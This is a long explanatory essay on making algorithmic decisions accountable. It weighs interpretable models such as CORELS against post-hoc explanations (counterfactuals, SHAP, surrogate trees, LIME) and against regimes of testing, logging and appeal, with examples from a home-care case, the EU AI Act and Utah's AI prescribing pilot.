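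Even when the conditions hold, a simple and accurate model is likely but not certain to exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning* offers a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, a simple model probably can too. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, while Rudin calls it the norm. In 2018 Fair Isaac, by then called FICO, ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that opaque models did no better on the data.

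Rudin also thinks readability can improve accuracy, a benefit that contests on fixed datasets don't measure. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But power engineers could understand the simple models, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. Those corrections improved the predictions far more than any change of algorithm.

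### CORELS against COMPAS

The best-known test of the argument compares CORELS with COMPAS on the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part, using rule lists built from the other nine. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part to the next, so the two were effectively tied.

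The two methods tie at a modest level of accuracy, as one would expect of a noisy problem. About 46% of the defendants faced a new charge within two years, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 54% of the time.

The comparison with COMPAS is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes it would be readable if its owner published it. Courts paid for a secret formula with more than 130 inputs that was no more accurate than three free rules. The rule lists also matched random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on the same data, and this result bears more directly on complexity. None of the models in these comparisons was a foundation model.

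### What the rule would require

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well, and holding companies accountable if they sell black boxes anyway. CORELS makes such a ban easier to enforce because it certifies how well the best rule list can do on a dataset. A milder proposal would only require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would force them to try those methods. Rudin doubts that the market will produce readable models on its own, since a company can hardly charge for each use of three rules that fit on an index card.

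Garrett and Rudin want a stricter rule for criminal cases, under which judges and lawmakers would "largely require glass box AI and ban black box AI". They use "glass box" to mean an interpretable model. The government could overcome this presumption against black boxes only by showing something like a compelling state interest, which they expect it could rarely do.

Garrett and Rudin's legal argument starts from defendants' existing rights to see the evidence against them and to cross-examine the experts who present it. A defence lawyer can't question a forensic expert about factors the expert can't identify. Errors also last longer when nobody can check a score. Broward County apparently used the wrong version of COMPAS for years, applying a score meant for parole decisions to people awaiting trial. After a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its software for analysing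 mixed DNA samples, outside experts found serious flaws, and the city stopped using the software. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that this program was secret rather than too complex to understand, so disclosure was enough to expose its flaws.

Even this proposal has an exception for better technology. Garrett and Rudin accept that new systems may soon perform much better. The government could use an opaque model with post-hoc explanations if it met the high burden of showing why a readable one would not be good enough.

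### Bad data and long models

A readable model can still be unfair. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants much more often than for white ones. The lists don't mention race, and the algorithm didn't use it when the researchers offered it as an input. But the lists rely on age and criminal history, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for the white defendants. Angelino and colleagues don't claim that their lists are fair, but they reply that people can argue about fairness much more easily when they can see the rules. Rudin and colleagues add that a large Rashomon set lets designers choose a model that also meets a fairness requirement without losing performance.

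This answer works well for variables that appear in the model but poorly for faults in the data behind it. The Florida lists predict new charges, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. Garrett and Rudin cite a Virginia report in which 45% of cases lacked the defendant's gender and 68% of larceny cases lacked the value of the stolen goods. A model written on an index card reveals neither problem. Garrett and Rudin concede that a judge who can read a scoresheet may still not know how accurate it is, and they also ask for public testing on separate data. Readability helps the home-care applicant find an error in their own file, but only testing would reveal that the authority had fitted its weights to thousands of other faulty files.

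Length is a harder problem. Each curve in an additive model remains readable however many there are, but no one can keep 200 of them in mind and predict their total. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. In a later essay, Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Some of the favourite examples fail the first standard. Hoadley's credit models, for instance, used between 27 and 36 characteristics.

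Rudin replies that designers can penalise a model's length, as CORELS does, and that a long model can still give short reasons if it consists of many separate grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. A lender might have hundreds of these grounds, such as having at least four bad past trades, or having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. A refused borrower needs to see only the ground that applied, and it will be the true reason. But several grounds may apply at once, so a borrower who disproves the one in the refusal letter may be refused again on another. To know this in advance, the borrower would need the whole list.

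### Rudin's position since language models spread

Language models have not changed Rudin's mind about high-stakes decisions. In a keynote reported by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for analytics, Rudin argued that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability often does not exist. Gulan quotes Rudin urging policymakers to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions "unless there's a compelling reason".

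Rudin has no readable substitute for language models. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), an interview published in August, Rudin says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. For image recognition, Rudin's group has built neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images, and that display the comparisons they used. Rudin knows of no equivalent for text, and compares what happens inside a language model to blending information into a smoothie.

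Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, or where a person can correct the output. The example in AIhub is software that outlines organs on a medical scan for a human to fix. By that test, a home-care authority could let a language model search the case notes for hospital stays, because an official can check each one against the file. But nobody can check a forecast of who will cope without help when it is made. The outcome is also noisy, so the Rashomon argument implies that a language model should do little better than a good points score.

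That implication holds only if both models use the same facts, but a language model can also use free text, such as a caseworker's remark that the applicant has stopped cooking or no longer answers the door. If such remarks carry much information, the language model could be more accurate, and Rudin's conditional ban would then let the authority use it.

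## The case for explaining each decision after the fact

Someone who is refused home care needs to know whether the missing hospital stay is why, and to be able to show it. They don't need to understand the authority's whole model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, built an alternative to readable models on this observation. They propose that an explanation can help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, or tell them what to change to get a different one in future. They argue that none of these aims depends on explaining the model's internal logic.

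They recommend the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose income is recorded as £30,000 and says it would have approved the loan at £45,000. An applicant who earns £45,000 can see that the lender has the wrong figure, and one who earns £30,000 learns how much more they would have needed. The home-care letter would say that the authority would have awarded care if the file had shown two hospital stays instead of one.

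If explaining each decision after the fact is enough, a ban on opaque models forbids more than it needs to. Wachter and colleagues cite the same seven-item limit on working memory as Rudin but draw the opposite conclusion. Neural networks already had more than ten million weights in 2017, so a law that required agencies to explain a model's internal logic to ordinary people could prohibit many standard methods. A duty to explain each decision would leave those methods available.

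The duty Wachter and colleagues propose is broad. People could ask for a counterfactual after any decision, favourable or unfavourable, whether or not an official took part, so an agency could not avoid the duty by having an official sign the decision, as it can with the French ban. The duty would also help people use their right under EU data protection law to correct inaccurate records. As Wachter and colleagues read that law, an organisation need not reveal which records influenced a decision, so someone looking for a mistake might have to check tens of thousands of items. Writing before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, they also thought the law gave no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision.

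A counterfactual is a claim about how the model's output would have changed if an input had been different, so anyone who can run the model can check it. A counterfactual about a second hospital stay can be true even if a second stay doesn't make anyone need more help at home.

### Searching for the nearest different result

Suppose the authority replaces its points score with a neural network that gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1, and awards care at 0.50 or above. The applicant's faulty file gets 0.46. The software now has to find an altered file, x′, that is as close as possible to the real file, x, but gets the target output y′, here 0.50. The method of Wachter and colleagues looks for the x′ that minimises

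λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the network's output for the altered file and d is the distance between the two files. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the applicant's real circumstances. The software starts with random entries, adjusts them step by step to reduce the total, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. This is much like training, except that training holds the files fixed and adjusts the weights, while the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the file. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals.

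Which file counts as nearest depends on how the designers measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the entries, after dividing each change by how much that entry usually varies from person to person:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of entry k, the median gap between people's values and the median value. Suppose the network would award care if the file showed two hospital stays instead of one, or a mobility rating of 4 instead of 3. If the deviation is 2 for hospital stays and 1 for mobility ratings, the first change has a distance of 0.5 and the second a distance of 1, so the software reports the hospital stay. If distance were measured in units alone, the two changes would tie, and the letter might mention only the mobility rating, which would be accurate but wouldn't help an applicant whose rating is correct.

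A poor distance measure can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. With a crude measure, the search returned races of 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7. The weighted measure gave sensible results. Three of the five students in the example needed only a different exam score to get an average prediction. The other two, both black, needed a different score and to be white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the network ignored it.

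The measure also treats each entry as though it could change by itself. This is a weakness in advice about the future, since someone who takes a better-paid job usually changes other entries on the form too. But it suits the search for errors, because a clerk can easily get one entry wrong and the rest right. Counterfactuals are best at handling problems like the home-care applicant's, and the search can find the hospital entry even if the applicant doesn't suspect a mistake.

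People who receive a counterfactual still have to trust the authority, which could run the search several times and send whichever result was least likely to prompt an appeal. Wachter and colleagues propose that it provide several counterfactuals, and suggest letting people or independent auditors query the model. The authority would have to archive the version of the model it used, or compute the counterfactuals on the day of the decision. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are not enough for someone who needs to know how the system works in general, and that they provide no statistical evidence about bias.

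### Dividing the credit between inputs

A counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough, but not how much each fact contributed to the output. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. The share of input i is

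φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The formula is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes when input i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

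For applicants who live alone, only two inputs are left, mobility and hospital stays, so there are only two orders in which to add them. The network's average output for this group is 0.60. The expected output is 0.50 given only the applicant's mobility rating, and 0.58 given only the number of hospital stays. Given both, the actual output is 0.46.

| Order | Effect of mobility rating | Effect of hospital stays |
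|---|---|---|
| Mobility first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04 |
| Hospital stays first | 0.46 − 0.58 = −0.12 | 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02 |
| Average | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The shares add up to −0.14, the gap between this applicant's output and the average. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must account for the whole output, a missing input must get no share, and an input whose contribution grows when the model changes must not get a smaller share. Shapley values are attractive to an agency that has to give its principal reasons because they produce a ranked list in which nothing is counted twice or left over.

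The calculation is rarely so easy. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so software usually samples them. A network also can't normally accept a file with blanks, so to estimate the output when only the mobility rating is known, the software fills in hospital stays from other people's files and averages the results. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which can pair entries that rarely occur together, such as perfect mobility and ten hospital stays.

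Shares can also mislead someone who is looking for an error. Suppose the corrected file, with two stays, gets 0.52. The missing stay then decided the case, although hospital stays have a share of only −0.03. These results are consistent because the share compares the file with an average applicant's, while the counterfactual compares it with the corrected file. But a letter that gave mobility as the principal reason would be accurate and still point the applicant to the wrong entry.

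### Training a readable imitation

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described an early method for building surrogates, called TREPAN, which turns a neural network into a small decision tree:

1. It runs the network on the training files and records each output.
2. It finds the question about the files that best separates one output from the other.
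3. For each answer, it makes up more files that fit that answer, has the network classify them, and uses the results to choose the next question.
4. It ends a branch when almost all the files there get the same output, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

The tree learns from the network's outputs, not from what later happened to people, so it also reproduces the network's mistakes. With only real files, the software would run short of examples deep in the tree, but the network can classify as many made-up files as the software needs.

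Researchers measure how well the copy works by its fidelity, the proportion of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same output. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write it as

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[T(x) = f(x)]

where T is the tree, f is the opaque model, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. With at most 15 questions, Craven and Shavlik's trees reached between 85.7% and 95.9% on four tasks. At 95%, a tree misdescribes 500 of every 10,000 decisions.

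The authority has both outputs for every file, so it can at least find those 500 and explain them in some other way. But comparing outputs doesn't address Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate may reach the right result for the wrong reason. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that any surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

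An overall fidelity figure can also hide where the errors fall. *ReasonX* (2026) measures fidelity separately at each leaf, the end point of a branch, so the figure covers cases like the applicant's. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 decisions end at leaves with 98% fidelity and 1,000 borderline ones end at a leaf with 68%. The tree then misdescribes 180 decisions in the first group and 320 in the second. Overall fidelity is still 95%, but a borderline applicant has a nearly one in three chance of getting a wrong explanation.

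Higher fidelity usually requires a longer surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of 32 medical models just by querying them. Its surrogates beat a human analyst's on 28 of the 32, but its formulas had a median of 128 terms, against the analyst's 42, and few patients could follow either. The surrogates did worst on neural networks, where they reproduced about 92% of the variation in the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that software can compile any random forest into a single tree that behaves identically, though the tree may be too large to read.

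Surrogates can also differ from one run to the next. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, and even with 20,000 made-up patients for each estimate, pairs of trees shared only 67% of their questions on average. An authority would therefore have to choose one tree in advance, or applicants with the same file might get different reasons.

Some surrogates cover only one decision. LIME, the best-known example, makes many slightly altered copies of a file, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that gives most weight to the closest copies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity on the altered copies, so high fidelity applies only near the applicant's own file. The result depends on how much the copies may differ from the original. Wachter and colleagues compare this to asking for directions north, where the best road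 for one mile may double back over ten. Their graphs show that a wider range can turn an apparent increase in the score into a decrease.

### A ranking against the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act names no method for producing the explanations it requires. In April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), ranked methods that work on any kind of model by how well they could meet the act's duties to explain. They read article 86 as calling for an account of one decision, after the event, that satisfies three criteria:

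- Faithfulness: the explanation includes the inputs that influenced the output and no others.
- Robustness: similar files get similar explanations, and manipulation is difficult.
- Low complexity: the explanation mentions few inputs.

They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on the components of each criterion. They gave half weight to resisting manipulation because they consider it only partly required, then averaged the three results. SHAP came first with 0.80. Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule that almost always leads to the same output, came second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses Shapley values to build a set of rules, was just behind. The table adds three other methods, with totals calculated from the study's scores and formula.

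| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Low complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Decision tree as surrogate | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ranking is reasoned opinion, not an experiment. ChatGPT drafted the first scores from the guidelines, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other and do not prove that any method complies with the act. The order held when they varied the legal weights, but they did not vary the scores themselves, and a one-point change could reorder everything below first place. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness also assume exact Shapley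 values, which can seldom be computed for large models.

The criteria also suit some purposes better than others. DiCE loses most of its points because it can return different counterfactuals on different runs. The home-care applicant would find two true statements, one about mobility and one about the hospital stay, more useful than a stable list of shares that puts the decisive entry last. A regulator comparing thousands of explanations might reasonably prefer the stable list.

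### When the file is text

These methods are easiest to apply to files with named columns. If a language model decides from the case notes, the inputs are words, and the software has to assign shares to either single words, sentences or whole paragraphs. Testing every combination of forty sentences would take about a trillion runs. Removing one sentence at a time takes only forty extra runs, but it fails when the notes repeat information. If two sentences mention the same hospital stay, removing either one may change nothing, and both will appear irrelevant.

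Attribution has a more basic problem in this case, because it can give shares only to words in the file, and the applicant's complaint is about a stay missing from it. A counterfactual can add the missing stay to the file.

Explaining decisions only when people contest them also saves computation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP by default needs 500 extra runs of the model to explain one output, and LIME needs 5,000. With SHAP, explaining 10,000 home-care decisions would take five million runs, while explaining only the 300 that people contested would take 150,000.

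Rawal and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2017 counterfactuals paper, propose a method that needs no extra runs of the model. It fits one additive model to a collection of past decisions and works out how far each word should change a reader's guess about the output. They tested it on a language model that predicted the results of appeals in Indian courts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.77 for agreement with the passages that law students had marked as important, compared with 0.74 for SHAP and 0.47 for random choice. They note that this score does not necessarily measure the quality of the explanation.

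The method also identifies what predicts an output, which may differ from what caused it. If one home visitor happens to see the least needy applicants, that visitor's name will predict refusals even if the language model does not use it. This correlation would interest an auditor looking for suspicious patterns, but it could mislead an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

#### Closed weights

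The search for the nearest counterfactual normally uses the network's weights to work out which way to adjust each entry. Many commercial language models are closed, so customers can send and receive text but cannot obtain the weights. One workaround is to study an open model that gives similar answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Surrogate Fidelity* by removing sentences from reading-comprehension questions and measuring how far each removal changed a model's odds of answering yes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, open and closed models had a median agreement of 0.67 on the answers but only 0.40 on the effects of removing sentences. The gap disappeared when both models answered correctly, but that is little help to someone who thinks the model got their case wrong. The study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because the probabilities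 behind their answers aren't available.

Another approach is to query the closed model on invented cases. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) prompts a language model about many simulated patients and fits a simpler model to its answers. A home-care authority could do the same with invented applicants. It would learn how hospital stays usually affect the model's answers, but not whether they mattered in a particular file.

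An official can test whether a detail affected the decision by changing "one hospital stay" to "two hospital stays" and resubmitting the notes, without access to the model's weights or probabilities. Since the answer may vary between runs, the official should submit each version several times. If the model refuses the application 19 times out of 20 with one stay and 3 times out of 20 with two, the missing stay almost certainly mattered. If it refuses 11 times with one stay and 9 times with two, the refusal was due more to chance than to the missing stay, and the applicant would want to know that too.

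#### Reasons as something to test

Officials can use the same edit to check the reasons a language model generates for its own decisions, including the step-by-step reasoning that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe. Since those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision, an authority under a duty to explain could treat them as a draft. If the stated reason is that a single hospital stay does not show sufficient need, an official can add a second stay and run the file again. If the result is still a refusal, the authority should not tell the applicant that another stay would have made the difference.

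This test is easy to run, but someone has to think of the right edit. With named columns, the search could try adding a hospital stay even if nobody suspected an error. A free-text file could have left out any number of things, so the authority will probably test the missing stay only if the applicant already knows to ask about it.

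## The case for testing, records and appeal in place of interpretability

An official can add a hospital stay to the notes, run the file again and see whether the decision changes without knowing how the model works. Advocates of testing and appeal would base the law on checks like this, so that it would no longer matter whether anyone can interpret the model.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose paper Pedeferri summarises in *Against Interpretability* (2021), argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms. People who demand it usually want something else, such as good grounds for trusting an output or protection against discrimination, and Krishnan thinks they should pursue those aims directly. An authority worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare its error rates for different groups.

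The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that regulators should treat opaque medical software much as they treat drugs, by demanding evidence that it is accurate for a particular use and confining it to that use. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. The approach suits foundation models, which have no single purpose. For example, an authority would test a language model on home-care decisions, with a fixed prompt, and if it passed, license it only for that use.

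In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what officials are doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires officials to justify what they do. In their view, American law demands neither in full, and an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. The home-care authority would explain that its model estimates need under a published policy, list the records the model uses, and report how the model performed in tests. This would justify using the model but would not explain why a particular application failed.

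It also assumes that the agency knows how its model works. An agency that rents a foundation model may know little about its design, but it can still explain what the model is for and publish the test results.

### The double standard between machines and officials

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When an official refuses home care, the applicant gets a paragraph of reasons. Nobody examines the official's brain, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision.

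In a classic 1977 demonstration, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but virtually all denied that position had affected their choice.

Human judgments also vary. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on using language models as examiners, cites evidence of this from marking. In the clinical examinations for British physicians, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study, 28 people marked computing work using the same criteria, and they hardly agreed with each other or with their own earlier marks. Officials assessing care needs, which is a different task, may be more consistent, but an authority would have to test them to find out.

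The double-standard argument shows that officials, like machines, are not transparent. The two still aren't interchangeable, because an official's written reason is useful even when it misdescribes how the official decided. If the official writes that one hospital stay does not show sufficient need, a manager can ask why someone else with one stay got an award, and can discipline an official who applies the rule selectively. A language model can generate the same sentence, but nobody can hold the model responsible for it. Advocates of testing reply that a named person should adopt the decision and answer for it. There is then someone to question and sanction, provided that person has really looked at the case.

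There is also good reason to demand more testing of models than of officials, because a fault in a model affects every applicant in the authority, while a harsh official affects only one caseload. Models are easier to test, too. Staff can run the same file through a model a hundred times, or change only the applicant's name, whereas an official would remember the file.

### What the authority would have to do

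Before using the model, the authority would draw a representative sample of, say, 2,000 past files and ask experienced assessors to decide each one without seeing the model's output.

| | Assessors would award | Assessors would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model awards | 740 | 40 |
| Model refuses | 60 | 1,160 |

The model's decisions match the assessors' on 1,900 files, or 95%. That total doesn't show which applicants the errors affect, so the authority also has to break the errors down by group. Suppose 200 of the 800 people the assessors would have helped needed an interpreter. If the model refused 30 of those 200 and 30 of the other 600, it wrongly refused 15% of the deserving applicants who needed an interpreter and 5% of those who didn't.

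This test would not catch the home-care applicant's problem. Assessors who read a file with one hospital stay would refuse the application too, so the authority would count the model's refusal as correct. To find faulty records, the authority would have to check a sample of files against hospital data or visit the applicants.

Once the model is in use, the authority would log each file, the prompt, the model version, the settings and the output. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, proposed a way to make such logs trustworthy even if the method stays secret. Before its first decision, the authority publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal on its model and rules. If anyone later swaps the model or rewrites the prompt, the new version won't match the seal. A zero-knowledge proof also lets the authority prove that a decision followed from the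 sealed rules without revealing them.

Kroll and colleagues aim for procedural regularity, meaning that an authority applies the same rules to everyone and sets them before it sees the case. A bad rule can still be applied consistently, so the seal can supplement testing but not replace it. The authority never holds the weights of a closed commercial model, so the vendor would have to create the seal.

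Monitoring is necessary because a test result can go out of date. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes reliability in terms of a model's overall track record, which is a guide to future cases only if they resemble the test cases. If hospitals start discharging patients earlier, a single stay may mean something different. A new model version from the vendor has no track record on home-care files, so the authority would have to repeat the test before switching.

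The last part of the regime is an appeal, in which an official reads the file and anything the applicant wants to add, then makes a fresh decision. The official should not see the model's answer before deciding, because they may then look for reasons to agree with it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is now trying much of this approach with acne patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. Nolla is a private company, so its prescriptions are not decisions by a public body, but the state still had to decide what to require of a system that does a licensed professional's job.

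The system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can only choose from a fixed set of treatments. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these are low-risk drugs that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules called hard stops block the case or pass it to a physician if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The safeguards that the office lists rely on rules that anyone can read and do not include an explanation of how the system assesses a face. An auditor who doesn't know how the system tells mild acne from moderate can still confirm that it never prescribes to 16-year-olds.

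Physician review loosens as evidence builds up, although two published accounts of the stages differ.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for up to 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after the system issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the system issues them |
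| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Auditors review at least 10% every month, plus every adverse event and clinical disagreement |

Before the system can leave the first stage, the office requires that physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and that it miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". According to Nolla, physicians have agreed with it more than 96% of the time so far.

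These thresholds are weaker than they look when few cases are tested. If physicians agree with 96 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%. When a test finds no failures in n cases, a statistical rule of thumb is that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So if 30 of the early patients should trigger a hard stop and all 30 do, the system might still miss as many as one in ten such patients.

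The third stage protects patients as a group better than it protects any one of them. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a random 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, and would have about a 35% chance of containing none. The state can learn from sampling that the system is getting worse, but most patients with a wrong prescription would have to notice the problem themselves. They can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour, without giving a reason.

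Utah also keeps someone accountable. Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance or insure itself. After a severe adverse event, the company has 24 hours to report it, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. By the third stage, however, the responsible physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions, so a court could question that physician about the safeguards but not about why a particular patient got a particular cream.

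Supervisors can disagree about how much supervision is enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state has since required Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before physicians can stop approving each one in advance.

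The acne pilot is only two months old, so it shows how to design such a regime but gives little evidence yet of whether the regime works. Its stakes are also deliberately low. The Utah office is less willing to test a system when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. A patient can stop using the wrong cream, but someone wrongly refused home care may go without help for months. Utah's system also refers people it can't treat to a physician, whereas a home-care model would turn applicants away. An authority could copy Utah's arrangement by letting the model grant applications and sending every likely refusal to an official.

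### Whether like cases get like answers

A model can agree with assessors on 95% of files and still make different decisions for two people with the same needs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how far accuracy and consistency can diverge. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants of the same task.

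The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across models, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

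The exam probably exaggerates the problem for home care. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Such errors are a concern for an authority that feeds in scanned forms, but much less so for one that uses typed notes.

People are sometimes inconsistent too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with human survey respondents. When researchers reworded a question about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models every time. But Scout contradicted itself more often than people did, agreeing with opposing statements about its personality roughly 21% of the time.

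None of these tasks is similar enough to a benefits decision to provide a figure for home care, but the authority could produce its own. It could take several hundred test files, write four versions of each with the same facts in different words, and run every version several times. It should report the share of files that get the same decision on every run alongside the accuracy figure, because a model can reach 95% accuracy and still decide borderline cases by chance. In live use, the authority could run each application several times and refer it to an official if the decisions differ.

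### The single case

In the authority's test, 60 of the model's 1,220 refusals were wrong, about one in 20. Someone who has been refused can conclude from this only that the refusal was probably right. As Huang and Grote put it, if a model is 95% accurate, the person contesting its output has to show that they are probably in the other 5%.

Huang and Grote define contestability as having information that gives grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. Developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable, but the person affected has to find the error in their own case. Huang and Grote acknowledge the double-standard argument and the drawbacks of explanations, but object that replacing explanations with expert testing would "take individuals' agency off the equation". Experts would vouch for the system, and the person affected would have no information with which to contest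 the decision.

The best reply about mistakes in the record comes from Huang and Grote themselves, who think it is easier to ask people to confirm their records than to hope that a counterfactual explanation happens to concern the faulty entry. If the authority had sent the home-care applicant a summary of the file before deciding, the applicant could have reported the second hospital stay, and the authority could have corrected the entry and run the model again. This works with any model, and nobody has to know how much weight it gives a hospital stay.

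Checking the record won't help someone whose file is accurate but whose application the model misjudged. The model might have ignored a visitor's remark that the applicant had stopped cooking, or it might have counted the applicant's ethnicity against them. Error rates by group can expose discrimination across thousands of cases, but Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against an individual. A right to a fresh decision deals with this if applicants can ask for a human without giving a reason, as Utah's patients can. They don't have to prove what went wrong, and the official who decides afresh has to give reasons they can challenge.

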